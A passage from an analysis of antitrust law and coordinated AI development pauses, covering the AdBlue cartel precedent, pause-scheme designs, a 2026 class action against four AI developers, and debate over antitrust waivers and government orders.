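On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on exhaust cleaning in diesel cars. Between 2009 and 2014 the three companies' engineers met to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed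 the cartel.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. But the Commission accepted some of the engineers' work, telling the companies that they could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards and develop dosing software together.

AI developers could answer that the carmakers limited technology that reduces harm, whereas a pacing agreement would slow the development of technology that could cause it. That is a good moral distinction, but both kinds of agreement limit how fast competitors improve their products. The distinction also suggests that an agreement would be legally safer if it set a minimum standard that any developer may exceed, because developers could still compete on safety. If they instead promised one another not to test more thoroughly than the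 standard required, they would be repeating what the German carmakers did.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain work on it and notify other developers, which would pause similar work. They would all resume once they understood the danger and had adequate safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this scheme, which differ in both legal risk and stability.

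| Version | Legal exposure | What keeps a developer from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Its reputation and its own fear of an accident |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High, with a risk of automatic illegality | The threat that others will resume, but no court |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Medium | Better detection, and a contract that may or may not be enforceable |
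| A law requires the pauses | Low | Inspections and government penalties |

Among the three private versions, those more likely to hold are also riskier in court. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Using one auditor only partly solves this. The developers sign separate contracts, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Courts can also infer an agreement among firms that sign matching contracts with the same partner, if each knows that the others are signing and that the plan depends on all of them. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court drew this inference about film distributors that had accepted the same terms from a cinema chain.

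Shared triggers also make membership more burdensome. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance per year of failing a test, and each failure leads to a three-month pause. If each developer pauses only for its own failures, it loses an average of 0.6 months a year. If everyone pauses for every failure, and the pauses don't overlap, each loses an average of three months a year. A developer that has fallen behind may welcome those pauses because they stop the leader too. The leader, however, has a reason to argue that its own models aren't similar enough to the failed model to require a pause.

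### The class action against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and hope to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and they want triple damages and an injunction.

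The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination to July, when leaders at the companies signed the statement about competitive pressure.

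The plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is their best argument, and *Professional Engineers* supports it. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

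The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to anything definite. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither promised to delay a particular model by a specific amount of time. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. OpenAI's pauses, for example, followed accidents with its own models, so it had reasons to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement made their service worse, which would be hard because the companies kept releasing better models.

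The companies therefore have a stronger defence if their promises are vague, but vague promises are harder to monitor and enforce. Anthropic's November delay has dates that outsiders can check, and it is easier to defend than a joint timetable because Anthropic announced it alone. The legal risk would increase if rivals promised to match it in return.

Private lawsuits have an effect similar to leniency. Each member of an illegal conspiracy is generally liable for all the damages, and a member that pays more than its share can't make the others reimburse it. Suppose four companies conspired and their subscribers lost $1 billion, which a court triples to $3 billion. Split evenly, that is $750 million each. If one company settles early for $300 million, the other three owe the remaining $2.7 billion, or $900 million each. Every company therefore has a reason to settle first, perhaps by offering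 evidence against the others.

SpaceXAI has tried to leave the joint case and send its users' claims to arbitration. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge not to allow this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The decision keeps the four companies as defendants in one case, but it doesn't settle whether they had an agreement.

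### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

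Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. The companies' request may have been broader than Amodei's wording suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

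Two former enforcers also saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He added that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products.

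The argument for replacing a joint slowdown with liability works best for dangers that a company can fix alone. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it would have a reason to slow down whatever its rivals did. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and its caution doesn't make its rivals' models safer. Liability can therefore only partly replace a joint slowdown.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, also thought that existing law could accommodate safety work. He said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was considering new guidance. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could cover developers' warnings about stolen models or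 dangerous capabilities. But the 2014 statement covers threat signatures and defensive measures, not release dates or spending on training, so it gives little assurance to companies that want to agree on the pace of development.

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "safety coordination" for both sharing safety information and agreeing to speed limits. OpenAI and the former enforcers have good grounds for saying that companies can exchange warnings and test each other's models without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks that existing legal routes allow more collective safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver. Amodei has the better case on speed limits. Six days after he raised the legal problem, plaintiffs cited his remarks about it in a lawsuit, and no assurance from the Justice Department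 could have stopped them from suing.

The proposals for reducing that risk offer different amounts of protection.

| Protection | Who can grant it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Explains which cooperation they are unlikely to challenge |
| A business review letter | The Justice Department | States whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan |
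| A statutory safe harbour | Congress | Can guarantee the rule of reason or limit damages for listed activities |
| An exemption | Congress | Can block antitrust claims over conduct within its terms |

Guidance and review letters don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though a court may find them persuasive. Such documents suit agreements to share information about threats, where the legal risk is already low. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would probably need an act of Congress.

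### How an exemption or a government order would change the agreement

An exemption would remove the fines and damages that make members want to leave. In the earlier example, keeping the agreement would again be worth 50 instead of 37.1. Developers could also write precise terms, compare evaluators' findings and discuss suspected breaches without creating evidence for a lawsuit. They might still be unable to sue each other for breaking the agreement, like the members of many legal cartels before the Second World War, but Congress could also make their contract enforceable.

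The exemption would need limits to prevent price fixing. Felstead, who favours a narrow mechanism, warns against giving AI companies a general release from antitrust law. Congress could exclude agreements on prices or customers from the exemption, require the parties to publish their terms, and make the exemption expire unless Congress renews it.

But an expiry date would also weaken the agreement, because cooperation could unravel backwards from a known end. Renewal helps only if it is likely enough. Suppose Congress decides each year whether to renew the exemption, and the developers race if it lapses. A 70% chance of renewal cuts a discount factor of 0.8 to an effective 0.56, still above the 0.50 the two developers need. A 60% chance cuts it to 0.48, which is too low. A longer exemption would make the agreement more stable but give the companies more time to abuse it.

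A government order would change more than an antitrust exemption would. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law isn't a conspiracy, so developers wouldn't need antitrust protection for pauses the law required. Regulators could demand records, inspect data centres and fine a company without waiting for its rivals to respond. Developers couldn't agree among themselves to forgive a breach, although a government might treat a company leniently if it considered the company strategically important. The order could also cover firms that would never have signed a private agreement.

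Several plaintiffs have asked courts for something similar. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Florida had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states later sought an order against OpenAI's work on self-improving models.

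An order against one developer could leave it as the lone pacer, earning 3 while its rivals raced. OpenAI's spokesman, responding to Florida, said that policy should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". The nonprofits' case would avoid much of this problem because it names five developers, including Meta, which the subscribers didn't sue. The other four are defendants in both cases, accused by the subscribers of agreeing to slow down and by the nonprofits of refusing to stop.
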